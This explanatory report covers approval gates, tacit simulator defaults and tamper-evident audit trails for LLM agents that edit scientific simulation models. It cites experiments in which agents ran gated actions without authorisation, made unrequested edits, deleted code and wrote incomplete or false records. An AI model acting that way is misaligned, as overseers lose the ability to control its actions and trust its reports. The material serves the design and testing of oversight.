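| A colleague tries to use it from another account | Refused, because the user differs |
| Someone presents the token again after 0.21 has taken effect | Refused, because the token has been used |
| The user comes back from lunch and clicks | Refused, because the token has expired |
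| The user types "go ahead" in the chat | Nothing, and the call stays suspended |

To write 0.09, the agent would have to make a new proposal. The software would issue a new token and show a new prompt, and the user would get another chance to notice the number.

The token guarantees that the software carries out exactly the call the user approved, but it doesn't help if the agent misreads the request at the start. If the agent wrongly proposes 0.09, the software issues a valid token for 0.09 and writes that value into the model when the user clicks to approve.

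When a user approves a run, an approval token tied only to the tool and its arguments does not protect against changes to the model file. Suppose the user approves the command "run the epidemic model for 300 days" while the model file contains the value 0.21, and another process changes that value to 0.09 before the run begins. The token would still be valid because the tool and its arguments are the same, and the software would run a model that the user never saw.

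OpenClaw ties each approval to the command, the folder, the environment settings and the contents of the files that the command names. It takes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do, and blocks the command if anything has changed since the approval. For example, changing 0.21 to 0.09 in a named file would block the run.

The protection covers only the files that the software can trace. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, file coverage is "best-effort" and does not include every way a program can load further code. Simulation scripts often read their parameters from a separate file while they run. If the software fingerprints the script but not the parameter file, a parameter can still change unnoticed. For a scientific model, a developer would do better to list every input file, or to freeze a copy of the whole model when the user approves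 it and run that copy.

Expiry is a milder problem. Five minutes is enough time to check a single number, but not to read a script of several hundred lines carefully. If approvals expire while people are still reading, they will learn to approve before they read. The grid system's token lifetime is adjustable, and a scientific tool could make it much longer if it also cancelled the token as soon as the model changed.

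### Testing the gate

Mylonas and colleagues tested their system on 118 tasks, from looking up measurements to running gated simulations. Four LLMs of modest size, with between 12 and 35 billion parameters, attempted every task three times, for a total of 4 × 118 × 3 = 1,416 runs. After each run, a program read the audit trail to check four rules:

- Only whitelisted tools had run.
- The agent had stayed within its limit of steps.
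- No tool with side effects had run without approval.
- Every figure in the results shown to the operator came from the simulator, the databases or the checked request.

The system broke none of the rules in any run, even when the testers manipulated the requests, the data or the supporting services.

Most of the 1,416 runs did not involve an approval. The evidence for the gate comes mainly from 180 runs, 45 for each LLM, and the software handled the approval correctly in all of them. A gate that wrongly let through one action in sixty would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 180 independent tests. These tests were not independent, because the same tasks recurred, and Mylonas and colleagues caution that their statistical bounds describe the benchmark and not live operation. However, the gate is ordinary code that follows the same steps whichever LLM sends the request. The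 LLMs completed between 90% and 94% of tasks, and compliance with the rules was 100% for every LLM.

The clearest evidence that the software prevented unauthorised runs comes from tests without it. When the protective layer was removed, the main LLM, Mistral-Nemo 12B, executed all 45 approval-requiring runs without authorisation. It did so again when Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the approval gate. Most of the 45 were ordinary requests for a simulation or a forecast, so the LLM was doing what was requested rather than disobeying. But its own behaviour provided no safeguard that could have replaced the gate.

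The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a typical answer for a single user took about two seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the LLM. The 12 to 16 milliseconds exclude the time an operator needs to read the prompt and decide, which in practice would be far longer.

### Who gave the approvals

In the tests, the program that ran the benchmark took the place of a human operator. It sent the approval to the software and then checked that the right call had run. This is a sensible way to test an approval gate, because a program can repeat the same approval hundreds of times and deliberately resubmit a used token. However, the tests don't show how a human operator would have responded to the prompts.

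Three test runs show why that matters. The main series used Mistral-Nemo 12B alone and repeated the 118 tasks five times. Sixty of its runs were ordinary requests for a gated action. In three of these, the request was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the LLM proposed switching off only one, the same kind of error as the transmission rate of 0.09. The software counted all three as failures to propose the requested action and, correctly, as successes of the approval mechanism, because the gate had held each proposal exactly as the LLM wrote it. A simulation with one line out can look reassuring when losing both would overload the network.

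The evaluation therefore shows that, under the tested conditions, no gated simulation or forecast ran without an approval from outside the LLM. It provides no evidence that an approver would judge well. Yan's experiment with everyday office tasks gives some reason to doubt it, because participants themselves had approved most of the unrequested actions that went through under their own standing rules. Mylonas and colleagues next plan to study operators in a simulated control room and measure, among other things, whether they notice when the assistant has answered from the wrong data.

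## What a proposed change can leave out

An operator who reads an approval prompt carefully can still approve a simulation that they would have refused if they had known more about it. The argument for this has four premises:

- A person can judge only what the proposal shows them.
- The proposal shows only the choices that the agent made and recorded.
- The simulation also depends on choices that neither the agent nor the user made, because the simulator filled them in.
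- Some of those choices change the scientific result.

If all four are true, a person can check every line of a proposal, approve it, and get a result that depends on a setting nobody considered. Such a setting is a tacit default, a modelling choice that the agent and the user left to the simulator without stating it.

### Four cases in the epidemic model

Tacit defaults are only one way for a changed model to go wrong. Suppose the user again asks the agent to cut contacts by 30% from the start of the run. The agent could respond in any of these ways:

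| Case | What the agent does | Where the user could notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and correct | Lowers the transmission rate from 0.3 to 0.21 | There is no problem to notice |
| Stated and wrong | Lowers it from 0.3 to 0.09 | In the diff, by checking the arithmetic |
| Unrequested change | Writes 0.21, but also raises the recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.14 | In the diff, as a second changed line |
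| Tacit default | Writes 0.21 in a new script that doesn't set the time step, so the simulator uses its default of one day | Nowhere in the proposal |

The unrequested change reduces the number of other people each early case infects from 2.1 to 0.21 / 0.14 = 1.5, and the share of the city that eventually catches the disease from about 82% to about 58%. A user who expected one changed line and sees two has a reason to ask about the extra one.

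The user gets no such hint about the default time step. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of 0.21 − 0.1 = 0.11 per day. With one-day steps, the simulator multiplies the number by 1.11 each day. With very short steps, the growth compounds within the day and the factor is about 1.116. By day 60, this small difference leads to roughly 5,000 infected people with one-day steps and roughly 7,000 with very short ones. The script would contain the same equations and parameters either way.

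### A compressible fluid that nobody chose

A real example comes from JutulGPT, an agent that the Norwegian research institute SINTEF built for its simulator of fluid flow through underground rock. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) asked the agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for a three-dimensional model of an oil reservoir.

The request described a block of rock one kilometre square and 50 metres deep, divided into 300,000 cells. The block had three layers of different permeability, bent into a dome. Four wells at the corners would inject water to push the oil towards three wells inside the block. Over ten years, the injected water had to equal one pore volume, the total volume of the spaces in the rock. The request left many other details open and ended with "Consult me for important decisions, and explicitly state all assumptions."

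Before writing any code, the agent asked the user about the porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space), the fluids' viscosities and densities, the starting conditions, the wells and the height of the dome. For each open question, it proposed a default and gave a physical reason. The user overrode one default, replacing a constant porosity with one that varied randomly from cell to cell. The agent then wrote the model, repaired several errors and completed the ten-year simulation, with exactly one pore volume injected.

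But nobody had decided whether the fluids were compressible. A common formula for density is

ρ = ρ₀ × exp(*c* × (*p* − *p*₀))

where ρ₀ is the density at a reference pressure *p*₀, *p* is the actual pressure, and *c* is the compressibility. If *c* is zero, the density is the same at every pressure. The agent had asked about the densities, but not about *c*. Its code called a constructor, a function that builds part of a model, and by default that constructor made the fluid compressible. The agent never treated this as a decision, so it asked no question about it and wrote nothing in its log of assumptions.

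This directly supports the premise that a simulation depends on choices nobody made. It also shows the limit of an instruction such as "state all assumptions", since an agent can state only the assumptions it has recognised. The premise that people can judge only what they see is slightly too strong, because experts can also ask about what is missing. An engineer who knew the constructor well might have asked what compressibility it used, although nothing in the agent's questions would have prompted them to.

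### Three agents rebuild the model

The default came to light because Lie and colleagues wanted to know how well a written description captures a simulation. They had the agent describe the finished model in three ways, from very detailed to very short. They then gave each description to a separate agent, which had no access to the original code and had to rebuild the model without human help. All three rebuilt models ran to completion and produced plausible flows, but they differed from the original:

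| Description | Fluids in the rebuilt model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for an exact copy, with formulas, settings and the random seed | Compressible, like the original | Different random rock properties in each cell |
| Technical report, with equations but no simulator-specific code | Incompressible | Different random rock properties and solver settings |
| One paragraph in the style of a journal article | Incompressible | The same kinds of difference, plus moved wells and a reshaped dome, which changed the pore volume |

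The rebuilding agents used the same random seed but drew the random numbers in a different order, so the rock properties differed. Lie and colleagues expect this to matter little here, because each cell's properties were independent of its neighbours' and the differences tend to average out. It could matter more in a more realistic reservoir, where similar rock forms connected channels.

Compressibility changed how the water moved. The model specified densities at the surface, where the pressure is 1 bar, but the simulated reservoir was at 88 to 90 bar. In the original model, this pressure compressed the oil and reduced the density difference between oil and water. The water therefore sank less readily, and the two fluids formed a patchy mixture. In the incompressible version rebuilt from the technical report, the density difference stayed at its surface value, so the water quickly sank below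 the oil and ran along the highly permeable bottom layer with a sharp front. An engineer predicting which oil the water would leave behind could draw different conclusions from the two models.

This comparison consists of images of where the water went, without figures for how much oil each version produced. The rebuilt model also had different random rock properties, so the images do not isolate the effect of compressibility. Each description was rebuilt only once, so the result of two incompressible models out of three is not an estimate of how often this happens.

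The journal-style paragraph also shows how a tacit default can turn into a false statement. In Lie and colleagues' account for general readers, none of the three descriptions mentions compressibility. But the published paragraph says the flow "uses constant densities", which most readers would take to mean that the fluids are incompressible. The agent that rebuilt the model from that paragraph was therefore following the text. If the user had been asked to approve the paragraph as a summary of the model, they would have approved a false description of the code.

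### How much defaults matter

The compressible default may have been reasonable, since real fluids are compressible and the user had not asked for anything else. A simulator's developers may also choose a better value than an agent would by guessing. In this experiment, explicitly setting compressibility to zero was arguably less realistic. But when a default is tacit, nobody has considered whether it suits the question, so the person approving the model cannot be said to have approved that choice.

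This problem predates AI agents. Lie and colleagues cite a carbon dioxide storage benchmark in which 18 teams simulated the same unusually detailed problem. The teams' unreported choices in setting up their models affected the results at least as much as the computational choices they had documented. Asking a human colleague to change a model instead would therefore not remove the risk.

However, many unstated choices make little difference. *ODD+LLM* (2026) examines simulations in which LLMs play the members of a society, and tests several plausible ways to fill in details that a description might leave open. The simulated people came to share a convention in every version, and only one choice, writing the LLMs' prompts in the first person, gave a result clearly different from the others. This is good evidence that some defaults change the result, but it does not support asking the user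 to confirm every default.

*ODD+LLM* also distinguishes between stating that a component exists and specifying it. A user could approve the proposal "the model uses standard fluid densities" without being able to tell from it how density responds to pressure.

Lie and colleagues propose that the agent keep a checklist of the choices that a simulator configuration leaves to defaults, and either record each default or ask the user to confirm it. They also want simulators to report the defaults they apply in machine-readable form, so that a complete list does not depend on the agent's knowledge. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) similarly proposes MechSim, a structured record of a simulator's assumptions, variables and mechanisms that an LLM can consult.

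Lie and colleagues recommend making a simulation reproducible by keeping its code, all its parameters, and the exact versions of the simulator and its supporting software. This would preserve the choice of a compressible fluid even though nobody had noticed it, but would not make the person approving the model aware of it. Rebuilding a model from its description can reveal such choices, as it did here, but doing this for every edit would take far more work than most edits justify.

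Lie and colleagues think better agents will make fewer explicit mistakes but "will not automatically make fewer tacit ones". That seems right for an agent that only writes better code, since calling the density constructor was not a coding error. But a more capable agent could read the constructor's source code and list its defaults if its developers or users asked it to. SINTEF has not yet tested whether a checklist would have led the agent to ask about compressibility.

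### Mistakes that the user can see

The other kinds of error, wrong statements and unrequested changes, are at least visible in principle. Both appeared in a user study of an LLM that writes reaction networks. A reaction network describes a system as a list of processes, each with a rate, so the epidemic model would need only two lines. Kreikemeyer, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Using (Not so) Large Language Models for Generating Simulation Models*, trained a small LLM to write such lists from ordinary language and asked five scientists to try it on systems of their own.

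The LLM did better on simple systems than on those with three to five kinds of individual and four or five reactions, for which Kreikemeyer and colleagues report that its models were reasonable but "never without mistakes". One participant described an epidemic in which healthy people first become latently infected. The LLM wrote a reaction that added a latently infected person but also kept the healthy one, so every infection would increase the population. For the recovery rate, the participant typed "05.", presumably meaning 0.5, and the LLM wrote 5.2, a rate from a description several messages earlier.

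Correcting the model could make it worse. Another participant described hunters and prey, and the LLM added a reaction in which prey appeared from nothing. When the participant objected, the LLM kept that reaction but set its rate to zero, and it also removed the prey's reproduction and the hunters' deaths without being asked.

The scientists could see these errors because each model was a few lines long and the interviewers had asked whether the result was what they expected. Someone who approves edits during a normal working day may look less closely. The study is weak evidence of how often current agents make such mistakes, because its LLM had only 7 billion parameters and its special training had not included conversations about corrections. On 200 single descriptions, the LLM produced the right model 84.5% of the time, against 99% for the much larger GPT-4o with examples in its prompt.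 Participants also wanted the system to notice when a description is ambiguous and check with the user, which would still be useful in any agent.

That depends on the agent recognising what it does not know. Lightfall is software for controlling instruments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments. It does not run simulations, but its agent also has to match a scientist's words to named parts of a technical system. In *Lightfall*, Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) describe a session in which a scientist asked for a panel to control several motors. The agent listed which device it would use for each motor and marked one match as doubtful. That match was wrong, but so was the match for a motor called "LL Z", which the agent had not marked as doubtful.

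The scientist corrected both after the panel appeared. Lightfall displays the agent's code before each action and lets the user refuse it, so the wrong match for "LL Z" was explicit. Marking only one of the two errors may have made the other look safer. Pandolfi and colleagues collected about 10 to 20 requests for panels in informal sessions and found that scientists often noticed what their requests had left out only once they saw the finished panel. Similarly, looking at a trial run before approving a change to a simulation model might reveal a choice the user had not thought to ask about, but it would not help with a default that produces plausible results.

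### When a deletion is hard to see

The display determines whether users can see a change they didn't request. Monks, Harper and Heather (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research*, used an LLM to recreate two published healthcare simulations, of a critical care unit and of hospital services for stroke patients. They built each model step by step, asking the LLM to add a feature and then testing the new version. At step three of the stroke model, the LLM removed a critical line of code that determined where patients went next. The modellers did not have it restored until step eleven.

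Monks and colleagues at first checked the code by reading each new version. They found this too difficult once the LLM was modifying existing code, because a reader has to remember a line to notice that it has gone. In the same eleventh step, they began using a tool that highlighted every difference from the previous version. They report that after this they did not miss any code that the LLM had unexpectedly removed or altered. They do not say whether the tool exposed the missing line, but it makes this kind of fault easy to see.

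They also added restrictions to their requests, such as "Do not modify the patient_generator functions at all". Such a restriction may prevent some unrequested changes, and a diff can show whether the LLM followed it.

The free version of Perplexity, the chatbot that Monks and colleagues used in 2024, often left out parts of the code to shorten its answers and lost track of the stroke model when the conversation became too long. Current agents usually edit files directly instead of reprinting a whole model to change one line, so they have fewer chances to drop code by accident. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of diffs than for how often today's agents delete code.

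A diff compares only text, however, so it does not show defaults that the simulator applies. In the JutulGPT experiment, the version rebuilt from the technical report contained two lines that set the compressibility to zero, which a reviewer could have found. The original model contained no corresponding line. If an agent deleted the two lines from the rebuilt version, the diff would show the deletion, but a reviewer would have to know the simulator's default to realize that the fluid was now compressible.

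### Labelling where each setting came from

JutulGPT's log and an ordinary diff show only the agent's own choices, but designers can build software that shows more. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent system that sets up simulations of flowing gas and labels each setting as either stated by the user or inferred from defaults.

In the worked example, the user asks for a simulation of gas flowing at twice the speed of sound through a channel with a step in its floor. The request specifies the gas speed and the step's height and position. The LLM extracts these three values and leaves every other field empty. Ordinary code then fills the empty fields with the defaults for that type of flow. The published record lists the three settings from the request and nine from defaults, including the channel length, the pressure, the temperature, the number of cells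 in each direction and the simulation's duration.

This method depends on the empty fields, which show that nobody has chosen a value. If the LLM filled them with sensible guesses, the software could no longer distinguish a guess from something the user had asked for.

The list covers only the settings that the designers included as fields. The simulation also assumes that the gas has no viscosity, which is the same kind of assumption as the compressibility of the oil. The published record, which is abridged, includes this assumption in the specification but gives it neither label. CFD Forge also fixes the numerical method and the types of boundary condition for each kind of flow, so the user does not choose them and they are not on the list.

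Fixing these choices in advance prevents contradictions like one in an earlier prototype, where the LLM chose the physics itself. For a flow without viscosity, it selected a model with viscosity and justified this by citing a turbulence model that it had not selected. But fixing the physics also means that a developer makes the decision before the user is involved, whereas the agent might at least have mentioned it.

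CFD Forge labels the settings on its list, which solves the problem of tacit defaults for those settings. In the epidemic model, a line such as "time step: 1 day (default)" would give the user a chance to object, although the stated default may still be wrong for the purpose. Oza and colleagues do not describe a step in which the user confirms the labelled settings before the run, so using the labels for confirmation would require adding an approval step.

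The labels do not prevent a choice from being stated but wrong, and they could make the error harder to notice. If the agent misreads "cut contacts by 30%" and writes 0.09, the label "stated by the user" would be misleading, because the user stated a percentage and the agent calculated the rate. A third label, such as "calculated by the agent from 'cut contacts by 30%'", would show the user which arithmetic to check. A diff is still better for unrequested changes, because a label shows where a value came from but not whether it has changed.

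The channel example has only twelve labelled settings. For a larger simulator, designers would need a way to choose which defaults to show the user. SINTEF's simulator can calculate how strongly a result responds to a small change in almost any parameter, including the grid spacing and the time step. Lie and colleagues suggest using this for tasks such as fitting a model to measurements, but a designer could also use it to show the most influential defaults first. The compressibility *c* could have been on such a list, since it is a number in the density formula. A choice between two formulas is harder to rank this way, and the software might have to run the model with both.

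## What an audit trail records and what it can show

Suppose the software lists the default time step next to the epidemic model's new transmission rate, and the user approves both. Three months later, a colleague asks why the rate is 0.21, who approved it, and what that person knew at the time. The model file contains only the number, so the colleague needs the audit trail.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological record that connects technical changes with the approvals behind them and exposes later tampering. They write about organisations such as banks and hospitals, where the evidence about a change is often scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. A research group has similar fragments, and each leaves out something the colleague wants to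 know:

| Record | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | The request and the agent's replies | Whether the change took effect, and with which values |
| Version history, such as git | Old and new files, with the account that saved them and the time | Rejected proposals, and what the approver saw |
| Scientific justification | Why a 30% cut in contacts should lower the rate to 0.21 | Whether anyone made or checked this particular edit |
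| Audit trail | The steps from request to result, including the decision | Whether the decision was scientifically right |

A version history can also name the wrong author for a change. If the agent works under the user's account, git may list the user as the author of an edit they never saw.

A transcript is hard to search, even when it is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this on artificial agent logs by searching for the safety rules applied to an action. Every entry found by searching structured records was relevant, compared with only about 1% of those found by a plain text search.

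### A complete record of one edit

Bindschaedler and colleagues record each agent action in eight parts, including the proposed action, the human approval, the command that ran, its effects, and the software versions involved. The approval part contains the approver's identity, the time, and the prompt the approver saw. The record leaves out the LLM's reasoning, partly because it varies between LLMs and versions.

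The audit trail for a scientific model also needs to record the model's assumptions and its exact version before and after the edit. The recorded versions help with a failure that *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes, in which an agent's later step overwrites a human correction. For example, a user might correct 0.09 to 0.21, and the agent might then restore 0.09 when it next regenerates the file.

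Here is a full record for the correct edit to the epidemic model, with invented names, times and version numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Cut contacts by 30%", typed by R. Okafor on 2 November 2026 at 10:02 |
| Model version before | Version 14, with a fingerprint of all its files |
| Proposed edit and run | Transmission rate: 0.3 → 0.21 per day; then run for 300 days |
| Assumptions | From the user: 30% cut. Calculated by the agent: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Assumed by the agent: the cut starts on day 0 and lasts, and the risk per contact stays the same. Simulator default: time step of 1 day |
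| Evidence shown | The diff, the calculation and the list of assumptions, saved as displayed; no trial run |
| Approver | R. Okafor, signed in to the dashboard |
| Time | Prompt displayed at 10:03:10; answered at 10:03:52 |
| Decision | Approved without changes |
| Model version after | Version 15, with a new fingerprint |
| Execution result | 0.21 written once; run completed; population constant; about 83% of the city infected |
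| Software | Versions of the simulator, the agent's tools and the LLM |

With this record, the colleague can answer questions that the file and the transcript alone would not settle. For example, at a rate of 0.21, the final-size formula gives about 82% infected, but the run gave about 83%. The difference comes from the recorded assumption of one-day steps, which slightly enlarge the simulated epidemic.

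Rejected proposals need entries too. If the user had first rejected 0.09, the entry for that proposal would list the decision as "rejected" and show the same model version before and after. Several such entries would suggest that the agent often misreads percentages.

The agent should not decide what goes into the record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that tools for recording experiments exist, but agents rarely check their reports against the recorded runs. It is safer for the approval software to write the entries, as it does for the Greek power grid's digital twin.

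### Event logs, cloned models and case bundles

A record of edits is more useful if someone can recover the model as it was at each point. Systems biologists usually exchange models in SBML, a standard file format. They typically attach one SBML file to a publication, although their analysis explored many variations of the model. *In Pursuit of Total Reproducibility* (Beber, 2025) proposes storing every change as an event and calculating the model from the events, much as a bank calculates a balance from past transactions.

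For the epidemic model, the event log might begin like this:

1. Model created, with transmission rate 0.3 and recovery rate 0.1.
2. Transmission rate changed to 0.21.
3. Recovery rate changed to 0.14.

Software that replays the first two events rebuilds the model with rates of 0.21 and 0.1, even if the model has changed since. An author could state which event each published figure depends on, so that readers could rebuild that version. Each event could also identify its contributor. SBML already allows contributors to be recorded for every element of a model, but Beber has only seen people do this for whole models, because tracking contributions by hand is so much work.

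This is a proposal, and Beber reports no working implementation. Its events describe only changes that took effect, so to serve as an audit trail it would also need events for proposals and refusals. Replaying the log restores the model but does not guarantee the same result. For example, if a new version of the simulator has a different default time step, the same events could produce a different epidemic.

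A simpler method is to keep the original model and edit a copy. CLB Engineering does this in HMS-Commander, its free software for automating HEC-HMS, a program that simulates how rainfall becomes river flow. The agent copies the model, edits the copy, runs both versions and writes a comparison. An engineer then opens the two models side by side in HEC-HMS and approves the new one or asks for changes, without needing to read any code. CLB Engineering says one kind of update takes 30 minutes this way instead of four to eight hours, but gives no measurements.

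The agent also keeps a written modelling log. In the documentation's sample entry, the agent raises the rainfall for a storm in Tifton, Georgia, from 7.2 to 8.4 inches because a newer official dataset has replaced the old one. The entry gives the time, the file, both values, the reason, the expected effect and the data source. It does not name an approver, although a separate report template has a section for the reviewer's sign-off.

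The entry also mislabels the new rainfall as "50% AEP" (annual exceedance probability), which describes a storm with a 50% chance of occurring in any given year. The entry concerns a 100-year storm, which has a 1% chance. The rest of the entry looks orderly, and its arithmetic is correct (8.4 is 16.7% more than 7.2). A reviewer who only checked that every field was filled in would approve it.

### What the case bundle preserved

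The case bundle keeps more than the model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, used one to screen designs for an injector, a device that sprays liquid into a combustion chamber. Their agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, worked with OpenFOAM, a widely used simulator of fluid flow. The bundle contained:

- the starting and boundary conditions, material data and solver settings
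- the injector's geometry and the scripts that divide the space into cells
- the scripts for running jobs on a remote cluster and analysing the results
- solver logs, a list of important files, and notes from reviews

Scratch files and large outputs stayed out unless someone needed them to explain a correction. Git tracked the versions.

Xiao and colleagues divide the work into two modes. In Build, an engineer works closely with the agent until the procedure is sound, and the agent then applies that procedure to approved variants in Replay. The engineer reviewed three injector geometries during Build, with checks including whether the software had identified the fuel and oxidiser inlets correctly, whether the mesh was adequate and whether the solver was progressing. The agent then turned the steps into scripts and replayed them on the other 137 geometries. All 140 simulations finished and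 produced the expected output files.

The batch also exposed problems that had not appeared in the first three cases. For example, connections to the cluster dropped, so preparation steps were moved into scheduled jobs, and a check against overlapping submissions was added to the scripts. Each correction was added to the bundle and applied to later variants. Faults like these in running jobs tend to produce error messages or missing files, whereas a wrongly chosen physical setting would have been repeated in all 137 replays without any such sign.

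In a separate exercise, four other LLMs each successfully replayed one geometry from the same bundle, using 56 to 145 tool calls. This is only modest evidence that the bundle works with different agents, because each LLM made one attempt and none tried the task without the bundle.

Engineers still had to approve each batch before it started and review the interpreted results before anyone used them. They remained responsible for judging whether the geometry, the mesh and the reported measurements were valid. If a new geometry or an unstable solver broke the procedure, the work went back to Build. The bundle preserves what the engineers reviewed, but Xiao and colleagues do not describe a field like the one in the epidemic record, which ties a named person's approval to a particular version.

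### Hash chains and missing entries

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone can quietly rewrite it. Suppose the misread rate of 0.09 reaches a public briefing, and the person who approved it later changes the log to read 0.21. A hash chain can expose this. The software calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of each entry and stores it in the next one:

1. Entry 41 contains the proposed value, 0.09. Its hash is, say, 7c2e.
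2. Entry 42 contains the approval and the hash 7c2e. The hash of entry 42 therefore depends on entry 41 as well.
3. Someone changes 0.09 to 0.21 in entry 41, which now has a different hash, say b90d.
4. A later check recalculates the hashes and finds that b90d does not match the 7c2e stored in entry 42.

The forger could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. To prevent this, the software can use a secret key to calculate the hashes, or regularly deposit the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit it on a public blockchain, which is useful when the organisations in a dispute have no third party they all trust. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite.

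*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a simulated credit-scoring system that used hash chains to record proposed changes to the rules that agents follow. All 540 logs, with 43,814 entries in total, passed a check that their chains were consistent. This shows that the software could write consistent chains at that scale, but not that the check would detect tampering, because it was run on unaltered logs. The experiment used simple programs in place of LLMs, and each approval was recorded under the software's identity.

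*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to tamper with short logs protected by a secret key. The forger, who did not have the key, changed, deleted or reordered entries or forged hashes. A check of the logs detected all 500 attempts.

Neither result helps if the entry was false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's software write false records in 28 runs. The software left out the LLM's reply in half of the runs and added a sentence the LLM had never produced in the other half. The hash chain verified all 28 because nobody had altered the records after the software wrote them.

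Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records left out tool calls that the LLM had requested. Careful reading often fails to reveal problems in a record. When human readers examined 115 records that each had one alteration, the majority verdict was correct for only 37% of the records.

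A second log, written outside the agent's software, worked much better. Comparing the two logs detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. For a simulation model, the second log could come from the storage system that holds the model files. If the storage system recorded four changes in March and the audit trail contains only three, someone needs to explain the missing entry.

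Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works out what such records can prove. A single change without an approval is enough to refute the claim "a person approved every change to the epidemic model in March", provided that the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires an independent record of every change and a valid approval for each. A research group that keeps only the agent's own log can therefore never fully support the claim, however well it protects that log. If part of the approval record is lost, an auditor may be unable to decide either way.

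### What existing rules require

Many scientific models fall under no specific record-keeping rule. Drug regulation is an exception, and it covers some simulation models. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires or that companies submit to it under the main drug and public-health laws. According to the legal text, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), such records need:

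- secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record
- changes that do not obscure the earlier information
- signatures that show the signer's name, the time and the meaning, such as review, approval or authorship
- a link between signature and record that prevents anyone from transferring the signature to another record by ordinary means

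Each signature must also belong to one individual, who may not pass it on. An agent that approved its own edit with the user's signature would break this rule. But Part 11 does not require the reason for a change or the assumptions behind it, so an entry with 0.3, 0.09, a name and a time could satisfy it. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, the FDA also uses discretion in enforcing some provisions, including those on audit trails, but not in enforcing the underlying rules that require the records.

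A newer guideline, ICH M15, deals with the science of models that inform drug development, such as a simulation of how a dose spreads through the body. It was written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry. The European text, EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July 2026. It recommends that developers use reliable, reproducible and traceable computer systems, justify their key assumptions and consider alternatives. They should also document and justify any departure from the planned analysis, and make the data, code and other files available to regulators. They should evaluate a model more thoroughly when a decision depends more heavily on it or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

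In the United States, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) states that the guidance is not binding and that companies may use other approaches. It includes AI among the modelling methods it covers, but has no specific instructions for agents that edit models. A company using such an agent would need a record of who changed the value and when, which Part 11 covers, and a record of why the value was appropriate, which M15 covers. Neither would normally apply to the city's epidemic model, unless the model became part of a submission to a drug regulator.

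The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging. As Zhao explains, it will also require that the people overseeing these systems can understand their limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Whether an agent that edits research models counts as high-risk depends on its use. Where the duties apply, Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence that the overseers understood the system's limitations or stayed aware of automation bias.

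### What a logged approval can show

In the epidemic record, a prompt appeared at 10:03:10 and someone signed in as R. Okafor approved it 42 seconds later. A reader can infer that Okafor had the chance to see the calculation. The record doesn't show whether Okafor multiplied 0.3 by 0.7, trusted the agent or was distracted. Timing can occasionally rule out a proper review, such as when someone approves a 300-line script after two seconds. A long delay proves little, because the approver may have been doing something else. A reason typed by the approver would be better evidence, though they could copy it from the agent's explanation.

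Saving the evidence shown to the approver still helps establish what went wrong. If the prompt displayed "0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09" and Okafor approved it, the error was visible and Okafor missed it. If the prompt only asked "Run the epidemic model for 300 days?", Okafor had little chance of noticing the error, and the developers should change the prompt. Without a record of what the prompt displayed, both cases would look like careless approvals.

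The trail is most useful once someone has found an error. An ordinary-looking entry marked "approved" gives nobody a reason to look for one, but suppose a colleague realises in January that the agent wrote 0.09 in November. They can search for every run that used that model version, restore the version before it, apply the correct rate and compare the results. If the software also recorded which graphs came from which runs, they can find the briefing that needs correcting.

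## How often people approve without checking

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it well enough to notice a fault. A single logged approval, such as R. Okafor's, cannot show whether the person checked the edit. For a research group with hundreds of such entries, the easiest summary to calculate is the approval rate, the share of all proposals that people approve. This rate is weak evidence of how often people rubber-stamp.

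### Approval rate and catch rate

Suppose an agent proposes 200 edits to the epidemic model and 10 of them are faulty. Four imaginary reviewers would score as follows:

| Reviewer | Faulty edits rejected (of 10) | Good edits rejected (of 190) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Catches 13.6% of faults, accepts all good edits | 1.4 on average | 0 | 99.3% | 13.6% |
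| Rejects ten edits at random | 0.5 on average | 9.5 on average | 95% | 5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In a 2026 experiment, people testing a coding agent caught 13.6% of faults. A reviewer with that detection rate would have an approval rate only about four percentage points higher than a perfect reviewer's. A reviewer who rejected the same number of changes as the perfect reviewer, but chose them at random, would have exactly the same approval rate.

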